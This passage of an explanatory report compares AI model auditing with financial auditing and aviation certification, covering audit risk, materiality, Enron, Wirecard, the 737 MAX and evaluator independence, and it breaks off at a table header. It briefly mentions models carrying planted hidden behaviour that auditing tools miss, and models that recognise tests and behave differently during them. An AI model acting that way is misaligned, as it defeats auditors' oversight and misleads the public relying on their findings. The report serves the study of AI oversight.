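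These measures have drawbacks. Each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems, and waiting periods make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts. The measures also deal mainly with pressure on individuals, but organisations can face it too. According to METR's account of its *Frontier Risk Report*, its relationships with the companies influenced its choices even though only Anthropic had hosted an evaluator at that point. Sending a different employee next time would not remove that influence. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, evaluators have little bargaining power under voluntary agreements, because a company that dislikes their terms can walk away. Access rights agreed in advance would help during an assessment, but a company could still decline to renew them. Evaluators can also become dependent on a company that pays them.

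Redaction rights are hard to limit because the same fact can be both embarrassing and sensitive. A description of a failure in a company's monitoring might help an attacker and also damage the company's reputation. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to control the text of their reports and to state whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. Readers would then know that something important was missing, but not what it was. Some agreements might also include an exit clause that would let the company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but the public would be least likely to see the worst results.

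Companies also have legal reasons to be cautious. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company might fear having to hand over an evaluator's findings. While assessments are voluntary, a company that agrees to one may take on a legal risk that its competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators warn the company about any legal demand for their records, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive details confidential. They accept that some risk will remain, because an assessment that could never reveal wrongdoing would provide little assurance.

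Documents alone can also mislead an evaluator, because staff may not follow a written policy. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR had only summaries of the company's conversations with employees whose survey answers had raised concerns. An embedded evaluator with interview rights could have asked those employees directly. The employees might still have withheld information or moved sensitive discussions out of the evaluator's sight. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend comparing what people say with internal records and the evaluator's own tests of the systems.

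## How does financial auditing produce confidence, and what carries over to AI?

Financial auditors also compare what managers tell them with company records and their own tests. They examine a company's financial statements, which show what it earned, owns and owes. Unlike AI auditors, they have settled rules for how much evidence is enough and how to report a conclusion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created, sets the rules for auditing public companies and inspects the firms that audit them.

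### From accepting the client to forming an opinion

Suppose a furniture maker listed on a US stock exchange asks a firm to audit its annual statements. Before accepting the client, the firm checks that it has the right expertise, that its staff own no shares in the company and that the managers seem honest. The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on auditors' general responsibilities, requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". An auditor fails this test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not be impartial.

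The auditor then decides how large an error would matter, a threshold called materiality. Under a test from the US Supreme Court, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly changed the information available. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires auditors to express materiality as a specific amount of money, based on the company's earnings and other factors. For the furniture maker's statements as a whole, the auditor might choose $500,000. The limit for a single account must be lower, say $50,000, because several small errors can add up to a material one. The auditor may set an even lower limit for sensitive items, such as payments to a business that a director owns. *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments* points out that outsiders in the United States, including investors, rarely see these amounts.

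Next, the auditor looks for places where the statements could be wrong. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on annual revenue might record January's sales in December. Auditors have to look for fraud as well as mistakes, and the PCAOB tells them to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

The auditor also tests the company's controls, the procedures that should prevent or catch errors. Suppose a manager must approve every payment. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor who can tolerate a failure rate of 5 percent might check 60 payments. If all 60 have a proper approval, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true failure rate exceeding 5 percent is acceptably low. This is the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule for chatbot tests, since 3/60 is 5 percent. If two or more approvals are missing, the auditor may stop relying on the control and check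 more transactions instead. If the auditor cannot test a payment because its paperwork is missing, the payment ordinarily counts as a failure.

The auditor then samples the transactions themselves. If the company has 1,000 invoices, the auditor might check every twentieth one and find that these 50 overstate sales by $3,000 in total. Scaling this up to all 1,000 invoices gives an estimated error of $60,000, which is over the $50,000 limit. The auditor can't find sales that the company left out by sampling recorded sales, so they also start from shipping documents and check whether each delivery has a matching sales record.

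Finally, the auditor adds up the errors that the company has not corrected, judges whether they are material and gives one of four opinions:

- An unqualified or "clean" opinion states that the statements are fair in all material respects.
- A qualified opinion states that they are fair except for a particular problem.
- An adverse opinion states that they are not fair as a whole.
- A disclaimer states that the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion.

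A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as a high but not absolute level of confidence. Accountants also offer limited assurance, which takes less work and leaves a greater risk of error. In that case the auditor reports only whether anything in the work suggested that the statements were materially wrong, rather than giving an opinion that they are fair. Under the IAASB's general standard, limited assurance must still raise users' confidence by a meaningful amount. US companies' quarterly statements receive this kind of review.

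### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on statements that are materially wrong. Auditors often break it down as follows:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the three parts of audit risk. Inherent risk is how susceptible an item is to a material error, leaving aside the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls will fail to prevent or catch such an error in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures will miss the error.

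Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5 percent for the furniture maker's revenue. The auditor assumes that a material error would occur without controls, which sets inherent risk at 100 percent, and judges that the controls would miss half of such errors. The allowable detection risk is then 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5) = 0.10, or 10 percent. If the controls caught no errors, the auditor could miss only 5 percent of them and would need a larger sample. If the controls missed only one error in ten, the auditor could miss half of those that got through.

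The auditor can combine sampling with other checks to achieve the 10 percent. For instance, comparing sales with purchases of timber might reveal revenue that the company could not have earned. If this comparison would miss half of all material errors, the sample can be allowed to miss 20 percent, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The PCAOB warns that the model is not a complete mathematical formula. The percentages in it are judgements. A larger sample reduces only the risk that comes from sampling, so an auditor who cannot recognise a forged invoice will miss one even after reading every invoice.

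### What the terms mean for a generative model

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not help users make biological weapons. Inherent risk would be the chance that the model can give such help when its safeguards are removed. An auditor can investigate this by testing a version that does not refuse. Control risk would be the chance that the model's refusals, the filters and the staff who monitor accounts all fail to prevent such help. Detection risk would be the chance that the auditor's tests miss this failure.

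Detection risk is the hardest of these figures to estimate. In AuditBench, the best set of tools missed the planted behaviour in 42 percent of runs. With the furniture maker's other figures, a detection risk of 42 percent would give an audit risk of 21 percent, four times the target. The miss rate for real flaws is unknown.

Materiality is also difficult because AI has no agreed unit of error. An accountant can add a $20,000 error in sales to a $30,000 error in stock, but an auditor of a chatbot has no way to add up a wrong drug dose, a racist joke and a leaked password. Even when an error can be measured, as when a developer reports a refusal rate of 99 percent and the true rate is 96 percent, the auditor still has to decide whether three percentage points matter. One successful request for a nerve agent recipe could matter more than thousands of harmless mistakes.

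Financial auditors also benefit from double-entry bookkeeping, in which companies record each transaction in at least two accounts. A cash sale increases both revenue and cash, so a manager who invents one must also overstate the company's cash, which the auditor can check with the bank. A chatbot's logs have no matching entry that shows whether an answer was correct or what the user did with it. Logs can also be incomplete. An auditor who samples only conversations that a filter flagged cannot find the ones it missed, just as an auditor who samples only recorded sales cannot find unrecorded ones. Some of a developer's claims about its operations can be checked against outside records, however. For example, an auditor could compare a company's account of its training runs with its bills for electricity and rented chips.

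Multiplying the risks can understate audit risk when the auditor's mistakes overlap with the developer's. Suppose the filter misses requests in Swahili because the developer tested it only in widely used languages, and the auditor tests it in those languages too. The auditor may miss only 10 percent of failures overall, but the figure to multiply is the chance of missing failures that got past the developer's controls. If that chance is 80 percent, audit risk is 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, rather than 5 percent. Financial auditors face this problem when managers who bypass a control also forge the documents behind it. It may be more common in AI audits, where developers and auditors often use the same public tests or ask similar models to grade the answers.

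Random sampling is also more reliable for invoices than for a model that can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Managers can lie about an invoice or hide it, but its contents don't change when an auditor examines it, so the auditor can generalise from a random sample to the other invoices.

### The institutions behind an opinion

An investor reading an audit opinion sees only a few pages and cannot check the work behind them. The opinion is useful partly because other institutions constrain auditors. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules for US companies, so auditors do not invent criteria for each client. State boards license accountants after exams and supervised work, and can revoke their licences. Investors can sue an auditor for approving misleading financial statements. Each listed company has an audit committee, made up of independent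 directors, that hires and oversees the auditor.

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit about 100 or more public companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. It must publish a report on each inspection, but criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay private at first. If the firm does not fix these problems within 12 months, the PCAOB makes the criticisms public, as it did with one firm's report in 2026. This gives firms a strong reason to act on private criticism.

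### Enron and Wirecard

Several of these institutions exist because earlier ones failed. Enron, a US energy company, used partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits, while Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, approved its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen could have lost both fees by challenging Enron.

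Materiality also let Andersen avoid a confrontation with Enron. In 1997, Andersen proposed corrections of about $51 million. When Enron refused to make them, Andersen approved the accounts anyway because it considered the errors immaterial. Enron reported a profit of $105 million that year, but Andersen had judged the errors against what it regarded as Enron's normal earnings, which were higher. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had already collapsed.

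Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Audit firms had mostly reviewed one another's work, and the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to review it instead. The Act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made the lead partner on each audit step aside after five years. It gave audit committees, rather than managers, responsibility for hiring and paying the auditor. It made chief executives certify their companies' statements and required auditors of larger companies to examine financial controls.

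Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that between 2016 and 2018, EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, and did not directly ask a Singapore bank about large sums that Wirecard claimed to hold there. Germany had accounting standards, licensed auditors and a financial regulator, but the regulator had filed a criminal complaint against journalists who questioned the company's accounts.

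A 2021 German law then required listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, restricted the consulting that auditors could sell them, and raised the caps on auditors' liability. It also gave the regulator more power to investigate companies' accounts. In 2023, Germany's audit watchdog fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

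Andersen found errors but did not insist that its client correct them, while EY did not get the evidence that would have exposed the fraud. Independence rules address the first problem more directly than the second. Someone auditing an AI developer could repeat EY's mistake by relying on the developer's summary of its logs or interviews without checking the originals.

### Did Sarbanes–Oxley improve audits?

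*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that the evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act caused the improvement was weak. Many rules changed at once for nearly every US public company, so researchers had few unaffected companies for comparison.

There is better evidence on inspections. Some governments did not let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed on US exchanges. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. The firms open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. These are indirect measures of audit quality, but the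 comparison is useful because both groups audited under the same US rules.

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after PCAOB oversight began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Oversight began at different times for different companies, which let the researchers separate its effect from that of other changes. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Act, and that these firms had been of lower quality than those that stayed. Together, the studies make a good case for inspecting auditors. They provide less evidence on whether the other reforms worked, or whether the benefits of the whole Act exceeded its costs.

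### What PCAOB inspections find now

The most widely used measure of inspection results is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor did not have enough suitable evidence for the opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives this share for each of the six largest US firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
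|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The rate fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025 for the four largest firms together, and from 26 to 13 percent across all six. Smaller firms tend to do worse. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found problems in 39 percent of all the audits they examined in 2024. Faults are more common still in audits of brokerage firms. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports them in 66 percent of those inspected in 2025.

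These rates do not show how often audits in general are deficient, because inspectors mostly choose riskier audits to review. A deficiency also does not prove that the client's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, points out that the latest six reports identified only one restatement, a correction to accounts a company had already published. But an auditor who lacked evidence could not have known that the accounts were right.

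EY attributes the sharp fall in 2025 to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests instead that the regulator may have become more lenient. It calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent for the four largest firms, and that the probability of a drop from 20 to 8 percent by chance was 1 in 14,000. Two of the four firms' reports also carried later dates than the others, perhaps because those firms had challenged findings. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, since the process is confidential. The continued high rates at smaller firms and in brokerage audits are evidence against a general loss of rigour, but not against special treatment for the largest firms.

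The suspicion arises partly from the PCAOB's political position. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of its board members. The PCAOB cut its 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million, and its board members' pay by roughly half. In August 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn) reported that the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

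The PCAOB remains in operation. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board approved both plans in November, although the SEC must still clear the budget. The strategy includes an overhaul of inspections to spot poor audits faster. The SEC has also given final approval to a new standard for audit firms' quality controls, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. In June, however, the PCAOB proposed dropping some of the rules it adopted in 2024, including one that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those controls.

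### What AI auditors can borrow

AI auditors can adopt many of financial auditors' working habits without waiting for new laws. The most useful may be the disclaimer, a statement that the auditor has too little evidence to form an opinion. An evaluator who lacked time or access could issue one so that readers don't mistake the absence of findings for approval.

An auditor can give reasonable assurance on narrow claims that can be checked against records, such as whether a company ran a test on a certain date. It is much harder to give that assurance on a claim that a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two of their four AI Assurance Levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

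| Practice in financial auditing | Can AI auditors use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before accepting a client | Now | An evaluator can turn down work for which it lacks independence, skills or access |
| Materiality for a single claim | Now | The parties can agree in advance how far a reported refusal rate may be from the true one |
| Materiality for a whole company | Not at all in its present form | Harms from AI have no common unit like money |
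| Evidence from the original source | Now, with access | An auditor can take logs from the system that made them instead of accepting a summary |
| Counting missing evidence as a failure | Now | This gives companies a reason to keep complete records |
| Limited assurance and disclaimers | Now | Both let auditors report honestly on incomplete work |
| Reasonable assurance that a model is safe | Later | Nobody can yet estimate how often audits miss hidden behaviour in real models |
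| The audit risk model | Now for planning, later for calculation | It shows where evidence is weak, but auditors lack reliable figures to put into it |
| General standards for what to measure | Later | Auditors still write most criteria for one engagement at a time |
| Licences and liability for poor work | Later | Courts and licensing boards need accepted standards to judge an auditor's work |
| Regular inspection of auditors | Later | The research supports it, but inspectors would need a larger number of completed audits to examine |
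| Double-entry checks on a model's answers | Not at all | An answer has no matching record that shows whether it was right |
| A single opinion for the year | Not at all | A developer can change a model or its safeguards within days |

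## How does aviation establish that aircraft are safe, and what carries over to AI?

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design before airlines can use it, and they keep authority over the design for as long as aircraft of that type fly. Financial auditors, by contrast, give an opinion on accounts that managers have already prepared. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a "type certificate".

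### The steps of type certification

The FAA and an aircraft's manufacturer first agree on the "certification basis", which is the set of rules that apply to the aircraft and any special conditions for its unusual features. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that the aircraft meets each rule (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). Both sides therefore know the criteria before most of the evidence exists.

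The next step is hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways each function could fail and work out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. The fire system reduces one hazard but creates others, since it might miss a fire or go off without one. The FAA's guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) tells engineers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight. No such failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it seems. Engineers therefore add backups, keep them physically apart and give the crew warnings, then repeat the analysis on the revised design.

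The manufacturer develops the systems under a controlled process called development assurance. Its staff write requirements, check the design against them, and record and correct errors. They also test the aircraft on the ground, in simulators and in flight. If the evidence satisfies the certification basis, the FAA issues the type certificate.

This certificate covers only the design. The manufacturer also needs approval for its production system, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had not put back four bolts that were part of the approved design.

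After delivery, airlines maintain the aircraft under approved instructions, and the manufacturer reports serious defects to the FAA. A manufacturer that wants to change the design must assess how the change affects the original safety analysis. According to the FAA, this assessment may result in a short statement that the analysis still applies or an entirely new plan for showing compliance.

### Software levels from A to E

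The evidence that regulators expect for aircraft software depends on the software's level, which reflects how much harm its failure could do. The main standard is DO-178C, which industry and regulators wrote together. EASA, the European regulator, describes it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* as a set of objectives, activities for meeting them and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells manufacturers to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

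The table combines the FAA's severity classes with the number of objectives, as listed by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aviation software. For some objectives, someone other than the software's developer must do the checking.

| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives with independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
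| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to be reliable | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, such as a routine change of flight plan | About 1 in 1,000, with no calculation needed | D | 26 | 5 |
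| No safety effect: inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

At Level D, the manufacturer must show that the software meets its main requirements and runs properly on the aircraft's computer. Level C adds checks on the detailed design. At Level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program reverses the engines' thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Testers would try it with both conditions true, then with each one false while the other is true. They derive the tests from the requirements but measure how much of the code the tests exercise, which can reveal code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

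However, software can meet all its requirements and still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C for the FAA in *Explicate ’78*. They found that the standard relies on a separate safety process to get the requirements right and often does not explain why its objectives are sufficient.

### Why testing cannot show a rate of one in a billion

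The target of one in a billion per flight hour comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways and divided the allowance equally among them. The limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a type of failure with this rate would have about a 10 percent chance of happening at least once.

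By the 3/*n* rule for tests without failures, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to show this rate with 95 percent confidence. Flying day and night, one aircraft would take about 340,000 years to reach that total, and 1,000 aircraft would take about 340 years. If engineers changed the software to fix a fault, they could not simply count the earlier hours as evidence for the new version.

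In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a slightly different target of one failure per billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the average wait for a single failure would be more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the software, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

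The first shortcut was to track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then predict its future reliability from the trend. Butler and Finelli applied this to data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that programmers had to fix would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The second was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the computer follow the majority. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Butler and Finelli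 concluded that proving independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system directly.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no other information should conclude from *t*₀ hours without a failure. In their model, the probability of running another *t* hours without a failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 without a failure, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. A good record with earlier products also gives limited assurance. If a company's method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, the same kind of calculation gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next will fail.

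### What the industry relies on instead

The FAA accepts that complex systems have too many possible states to test them all, so it relies on development assurance, along with backups and engineers' judgement. Regulators do not ask manufacturers to prove by testing that software meets the billion-hour figure. Manufacturers calculate probabilities mainly for combinations of equipment failures, using data on how often parts break.

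Much of the confidence in a new aircraft comes from knowledge that existed before it was designed. Engineers can predict how a wing will bend and build it to withstand more than the expected load. They can also change a proven design in small steps. Littlewood and Strigini point out that these methods work less well for software, because a small change in the input can produce a completely different result. Software may also have no equivalent of a heavier load that would reveal a hidden weakness.

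When Rushby reviewed aviation's safety record in 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. He credited the standards, along with careful accident investigation, experienced manufacturers and the similarity of one airliner to the next. The record was strong evidence that the whole system worked, but weaker evidence that DO-178B, the version of the software standard then in use, was effective, because its effect is hard to separate from those of the other factors.

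Critics had long objected to the gap between the target and the evidence, and some defenders replied that regulators were right not to demand proof that nobody could supply. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, answered that regulators should state how confident they are, because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone measures it. They argued that careful development is mainly evidence that software may have no dangerous faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. They also complained that the industry had collected little data on which practices worked.

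Another option is to rely less on the software. British guidelines for nuclear plants told designers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection than this had to get it from a separate system.

### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every document and test, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a "fox guarding the henhouse", but notes that these employees know their systems better than an outsider could. Since 2009, Boeing has managed its own unit of such employees under FAA supervision.

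Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, false readings from one sensor made a flight-control program called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS did what its requirements specified, so checking the code against them would not have prevented the crashes. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that the program could move part of the tail about four times as far.

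Several official inquiries examined how the FAA had approved this design. In one, an international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents did not present MCAS as a complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about it to assess it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

In September 2020, a US House committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of safety concerns but had not passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary had concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective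 and should continue. The two committees' views are compatible if delegation works only when the regulator understands the design well enough to question what the delegates tell it.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects for delegated work, and managers who interfere with that work risk fines. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature.

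The changes reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it. In February 2024, an expert panel created under the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against these employees harder, but that managers could still affect their pay and job security. The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a power it had withdrawn after the crashes and later production problems.

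### How accidents and near misses lead to new rules

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents separately from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline or manufacturer. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. The NTSB can demand evidence, but it can only recommend changes, not order them.

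Investigators also need to learn about mistakes that did not cause an accident. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which makes it easier for people to trust it with reports of their own mistakes. The reports can reveal new hazards but not how common they are, because reporting is voluntary.

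The FAA can turn a finding into an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change an aircraft. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, it ordered airlines to add pilot instructions to their flight manuals. In December 2018, it estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it still allowed the MAX to fly until after the second crash. In November 2020, it issued a directive that allowed the aircraft to return to service only with new software that compares readings from two sensors.

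The crashes also changed how manufacturers must account for pilots in a hazard analysis. In 2019, the NTSB criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to several alarms at once. The 2020 Act required the FAA to pay more attention to response times. The FAA revised its guidance in 2024, about five years after the NTSB's criticism, and now tells manufacturers to verify that the crew will notice a warning and can act on it in time.

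### What AI developers and auditors can borrow

An AI developer can adopt aviation's order of work immediately. It can agree on criteria with an auditor before testing, list possible failures, and demand more evidence about those that would do more harm. For a chatbot, a clumsy answer might count as a minor failure, while useful help with a biological weapon might count as a catastrophic one. Someone outside the development team would then have to check more of the evidence about weapons than about clumsy answers.

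The rule about single failures also carries over. A developer could assume that an attacker will get past the model's refusals, then ask what else would prevent serious harm. A filter and a team that monitors accounts might be backups. However, the experiment with 27 programs suggests that developers should not multiply the failure rates of safeguards that may share a weakness. Two filters trained on similar examples, for instance, may miss the same request.

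Requirements are harder to apply to AI. Engineers can specify when a fire system should release its gas, but nobody can list the right answer to every question a chatbot might receive. Developers can still write requirements for narrow functions, such as blocking a payment until a person approves it. Ordinary software can enforce that rule outside the model, where engineers can inspect and test it.

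Level A evidence also depends on understanding the design. An engineer can trace a requirement to particular lines of code and check that tests exercise them. A language model's answers depend mainly on billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand, so testers could exercise every line of the code that runs the model without learning how it would respond to a new request. Interpretability tools may eventually help, but auditing games have shown that they are still unreliable.

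It is easier to get enough trials for chatbots than for aircraft, since a service with 100 million conversations a day would reach 3 billion in a month. But someone has to recognise the wrong or dangerous answers, and users may be harmed while the evidence accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini similarly noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but that the results then depended on whether the simulation was realistic and whether the testers could judge each output correctly.

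Confidential reporting requires no theory of how a model works. Staff at AI companies could report near misses to a neutral body that removes their names and looks for patterns across companies. Independent investigation would also help, but investigators would need the power to choose what they examine. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose the week of activity that the outside investigators studied. An aviation accident board can look at earlier events without the manufacturer's permission.

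Embedded evaluators would work among an AI company's staff, as the FAA's delegates did at Boeing on the 737 MAX. Like those delegates, they would need a channel that the company's managers cannot block for reporting concerns.

### Is aviation too slow to be a model for AI?

New generations of airliners arrive 10 or 20 years apart. The software standard has also changed slowly. Versions appeared in 1982, 1985 and 1992, and the next, DO-178C, came almost two decades later. An AI developer may change its model or safeguards within weeks. If every change needed a new type certificate, the approved version could be obsolete before anyone used it. The delay could also keep a developer from fixing a dangerous fault.

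One reply is that aviation repeats only the parts of the safety analysis that a change affects, not the whole process. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, and review major releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated checks would monitor the model's behaviour and settings for changes.

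This answers the objection for governance, security and the ordinary software around a model, but it is less convincing for the model itself. An aircraft engineer can often show that a new fire sensor does not affect the landing gear, but a developer that retrains a model to write better code cannot yet show in the same way that the model's answers about medicine have not changed. Until developers can show this, auditors have to repeat many of their tests after each important change, and developers have to limit the damage that an untested change could do.

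## Do AI audits share a vocabulary and standards?

AI developers and their assessors have no agreed criteria like those used to certify aircraft, and they often haven't agreed on what to call the work. If three developers each announce that their chatbot has passed an "independent audit", they may be describing different kinds of assessment.

Developer A hired a firm to send prompts through its API for two weeks. The testers never saw how the company protects the model's weights or uses unreleased models, but customers might still conclude that the whole company is careful. Developer B obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate after a certifier examined how the company manages risk. Customers might mistakenly assume that someone tried to make the chatbot misbehave. Developer C let evaluators read internal records and interview staff. The evaluators saw only the records the company showed them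 and may never have tested the chatbot, but customers might take their review as proof that the company hid nothing.

Published work uses the word "audit" inconsistently too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any formal evaluation of a model, which could include Developer A's two weeks of prompts. Brundage and colleagues would not count those prompts alone as an audit. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, excludes auditing from its scope.

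"Independent" also has more than one definition. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it means that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also rules out evaluators that do other significant business with frontier developers. A large consulting firm with a big contract from a developer might meet Anthropic's definition, because it could survive without the contract, but fail the Forum's.

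In September 2026, several AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not say who qualifies or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different reviews. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both terms undefined.

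### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which would show how much work an auditor did to reach a conclusion. A higher level would mean more confidence in the conclusion, not a safer company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can detect |
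|---|---|---|---|---|
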